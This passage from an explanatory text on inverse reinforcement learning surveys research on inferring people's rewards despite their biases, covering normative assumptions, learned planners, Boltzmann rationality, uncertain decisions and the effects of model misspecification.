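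Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising complex rewards favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is always zero, while penalising complex planners favours the greedy one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation, because its planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as the belief that people rarely aim for what they like least.

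Looking inside the planner might supply some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. If she wants money, she has estimated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has estimated from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

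If Alice were a computer program, we could read which estimate it uses and whether it calls when that estimate is high or low. But we would have to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability. With a human Alice, we would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain. We could instead watch her play when she already knows Bob's hand, but we would be assuming that she acts on her goals.

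Normative assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI system shows the driver an advert, and the driver starts buying coffee. The driver may have learned about something they like, or the advert may have made them act against their goals. A system built on the assumption that people always buy what they want will count both cases as a success.

### Learning biases from demonstrations

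The impossibility theorem assumes that the person could have any planner. A learner that excludes some planners may do much better, and the practical question is how much it has to exclude.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Their simulated demonstrators moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was rational, one was shortsighted, two gave nearby rewards too much weight, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for a total of twelve.

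They assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every grid. Since this still allows the reversed explanation, they tried two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the reward for some tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
- The demonstrator is close to rational. The learner first trained the network on simulated rational behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

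The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

| Learner | Average over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner from a near-rational start | 86.4% |
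| Learns the planner without that start | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row actually predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the rational demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner with a near-rational start. Accurate predictions in new environments are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

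The neural network was also a poor substitute for exact planning. For the six demonstrators without noise, a learner that used an exact planner and assumed near-rationality earned about 96% on average, even though most of these demonstrators were biased. The network trained on known rewards earned about 87%. For the six noisy demonstrators, however, the network earned about 92% and the learner with the exact planner about 48%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases from data would need better neural planners, and that for now it would be sensible to combine data with knowledge of human biases.

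These results are from 2019 and involve only simulated people. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) credits Shah and colleagues with pioneering learned models of behaviour, but argues that no such model will ever be completely accurate. Later researchers have studied how much a learner could gain from an exact model of a bias, and how much harm an inexact one would do.

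### Known biases can reveal more than rationality

Suppose the learner knows that the driver overvalues the first stop by a factor of four. If this driver goes to the gym anyway, the gym must be worth at least four times as much to them as the café. If a perfectly rational driver did the same, the learner could infer only that the gym is worth more.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect in simulations, including one of a car merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not the driver cares about speed, so this behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A shortsighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake. With four possible rewards, a learner that knew the planning horizon gave the true reward a typical probability of 50% when the driver looked three steps ahead. At seven steps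 it gave 25%, which is no better than guessing.

They also tried eight kinds of bias in small random environments. For every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the teacher's behavior revealed more about the goal than perfectly rational behavior did.

Random mistakes can help for the same reason, since a Boltzmann-rational person's choices show how much better one option is than another. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible rewards, there are cases where a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies the true reward and a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about it.

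This benefit depends on knowing the bias, including its strength, which for random mistakes is $\beta$.

### Decisions under uncertainty

A learner may not need to know a person's biases exactly if the person often faces uncertain decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is $c$ for treating a patient who isn't having one and $1-c$ for failing to treat a patient who is. The learner tries to infer $c$.

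If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treatment has an expected loss of $c(1-q)$ and doing nothing has an expected loss of $(1-c)q$. Treatment is at least as good as doing nothing when $q \ge c$. A doctor with $c = 0.2$ therefore treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack, and considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat exactly the patients with heart attacks, whatever their $c$, so no number of decisions would identify $c$. Decisions about borderline patients do narrow it down. For example, a doctor who treats patients with a 22% chance of a heart attack but not those with an 18% chance has a $c$ between those figures.

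To estimate $c$ within $\epsilon$, the learner needs to see at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below it. If patients near the threshold have a probability density of at least $p_c$, the chance that $m$ patients include nobody in one of these ranges is at most $e^{-mp_c\epsilon}$. The learner therefore succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}.$$

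If all values of $q$ are equally common, then $p_c = 1$, and 185 decisions are enough to find $c$ within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the learner needs about 1,850. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

The result also covers some doctors who make poor use of the evidence. Suppose a doctor with $c = 0.2$ looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A patient may have a 40% chance of a heart attack given all the test results but only a 10% chance given those two, so the doctor won't treat this patient. A learner that assumes the doctor used all the results will wrongly conclude that $c$ is above 0.4. A learner that knows which results the doctor used can replace 40% with 10% and apply the same formula. Laidlaw and Russell's proof requires that raising $c$ never changes the doctor's best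 available rule from not treating a patient to treating them.

If the learner doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions that is enough grows, apart from logarithms, as

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon} + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right)\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{p_c},$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the possible rules are. The number $\alpha$ comes from an extra condition. If doctors who use different evidence could almost reproduce this doctor's decisions, they must also be able to almost reproduce the decisions this doctor would make with a slightly different $c$. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which the condition fails and $c$ isn't identified.

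Knowing only that the doctor is close to optimal isn't enough either. A doctor who treats everyone above 25% may have $c = 0.25$, or may have $c = 0.2$ and be slightly too reluctant. Even unlimited data wouldn't rule out either explanation. A learner needs to know something about the form of the doctor's mistakes as well as their size.

The method also makes the normative assumption that correct decisions are better than incorrect ones. Without it, the learner couldn't rule out that the doctor wants to harm patients and is systematically bad at it. The learner must also know how likely a heart attack is for each patient and assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, which people often don't do.

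### A teacher who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that other models of people's biases assume that behaviour doesn't change over time. They study a teacher who improves, such as someone trying different kinds of film.

One version assumes only that the teacher's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. The learner can then do well by predicting that the teacher's last choice is the best option. Its total loss is at most 1 more than the teacher's, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But it can't learn how good the other options are. For example, if a viewer always watches thrillers, the learner can't tell whether the viewer dislikes comedies or enjoys both equally.

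The other version assumes that the teacher makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards. The learner can then treat the teacher's whole history as if the teacher had known the rewards all along. Suppose a viewer chooses thrillers and comedies equally often for 100 films, then settles on thrillers 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the true difference in reward is 1.39. The learner estimates 1.21 after 1,000 films and 1.37 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the history.

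Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way for any number of options, and extend the result to tasks with several states. In those tasks the learner recovers the long-run value of each action instead of its immediate reward. The learner has to know $\beta$ and fix a constant for each state, and the guarantee is weak for options that the teacher rarely chooses. The guarantee also requires the teacher's mistakes to fade, so it doesn't cover a driver who never stops giving in to temptation each morning.

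### Which false assumptions are harmless

All of these methods make assumptions about the teacher that are probably not quite true. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in such assumptions a learner can tolerate. Suppose the learner assumes that a teacher with reward $R$ follows policy $f(R)$, but real teachers follow $g(R)$. If the true reward is $R_2$, then with unlimited data the learner settles on some $R_1$ for which $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$. The error is harmless if $R_1$ and $R_2$ always agree on what the developer needs to know, such as which policies are best or how all policies rank.

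| The learner assumes that the teacher | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking isn't identified even if the assumption is true |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are still the most common and no action has zero probability | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximises return plus a bonus for variety | No simple description | A wrong size of bonus |

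The Boltzmann-rational teacher here scores each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. The table suggests that this model is a good default for finding the best policy, because it doesn't matter how often the teacher errs or which mistakes they prefer, as long as the best action is still their most common one. That condition fails for the driver who gives in to temptation on most mornings.

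Skalse and Abate also prove that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. Suppose the café is worth 1 immediately and the gym is worth 2 three days later. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 values the gym at $2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.25$ and, with $\beta = 1$, stops at the café 68% of the time. A learner that is given the café's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the gym is worth $0.25/0.9^3 = 0.34$. A robot that plans with that estimate and a discount factor of 0.9 would choose the café, although it should choose the gym, whose true discounted value is $2 \times 0.9^3 = 1.46$.

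This theorem requires the set of optimal policies to be exactly right, so it doesn't show that a tiny error in the discount factor is seriously harmful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis to small changes in the policy and to wrong parameters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the human model.

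For any model with continuous actions and any finite set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a worst-case teacher who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The construction makes the recorded actions vastly more likely under one particular reward. For example, it could multiply the probability density by a billion in an interval a trillionth as wide as the range of actions. That interval still contains only about one action in a thousand, so the teacher's overall behaviour barely changes. But if the recorded action falls there, it is overwhelming evidence for a reward other than the one the learner infers.

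No real person is likely to have biases concentrated on exactly the actions in a data set. Hong and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. If $D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's behaviour and the model's, and $k$ measures how strongly the condition holds, then

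$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{k}\,D.$$

Halving the model's error halves this limit. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems. A small error in the reward can still lead to a bad policy if the environment magnifies the error.

Hong and colleagues also tested this on a game in which players land a spacecraft and the unknown reward is the position of the landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and treated that policy as the true teacher. As they moved the learner's model of the teacher from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. The result is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model of the teacher would identify the reward, so their proof and experiments don't cover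 cases where it wouldn't.

Large errors are more dangerous. Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person had a different bias could produce worse estimates than ignoring the demonstrations. A shortsighted person may settle for a small reward without looking far enough ahead to notice a large one, and the learner concludes that the large one isn't worth having. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann model, so a developer who suspects shortsightedness should include it in the model even if they can't measure it precisely.

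### Checking the assumptions

A developer can sometimes check these assumptions by changing the teacher's situation. To check whether someone plans in the same way across tasks, the developer can pay them to pursue assigned goals in several tasks, learn their planner from some of the tasks, and use it to try to recover the goals in the others. Failure would show that the planner doesn't transfer, but success would be less conclusive because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people may use special shortcuts in tasks they know well.

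For the doctor, the developer can write pairs of cases that differ in only one test result. If changing the result never changes the decision, the doctor probably ignores that test. For a teacher who is still learning, the developer can check whether recent choices have stopped changing, although a lasting bad habit would also produce stable choices.

Payments at different dates can test assumptions about patience. Shah and colleagues describe people who prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but who on day 30 take the \$100 instead of waiting one more day for \$110. No fixed discount factor explains both choices if these people value money the same throughout.

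People sometimes reveal a temptation by what they do to avoid it. One of Shah and colleagues' simulated demonstrators foresees that it will give in to a small nearby reward and takes a longer, riskier route around it. If the driver took a longer road to the gym to avoid passing the café, that would be good evidence that they want to get fit. The inference would still rely on the normative assumption that plans people make in advance reflect their goals better than choices they make on the spot.

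Reversed explanations pass all of these checks. Someone who hates money and always does what they like least will collect the same payments, take the same detours and give the same answers as an ordinary person. The developer has to rule this out by assumption, but that assumption is far easier to defend than an exact discount factor.
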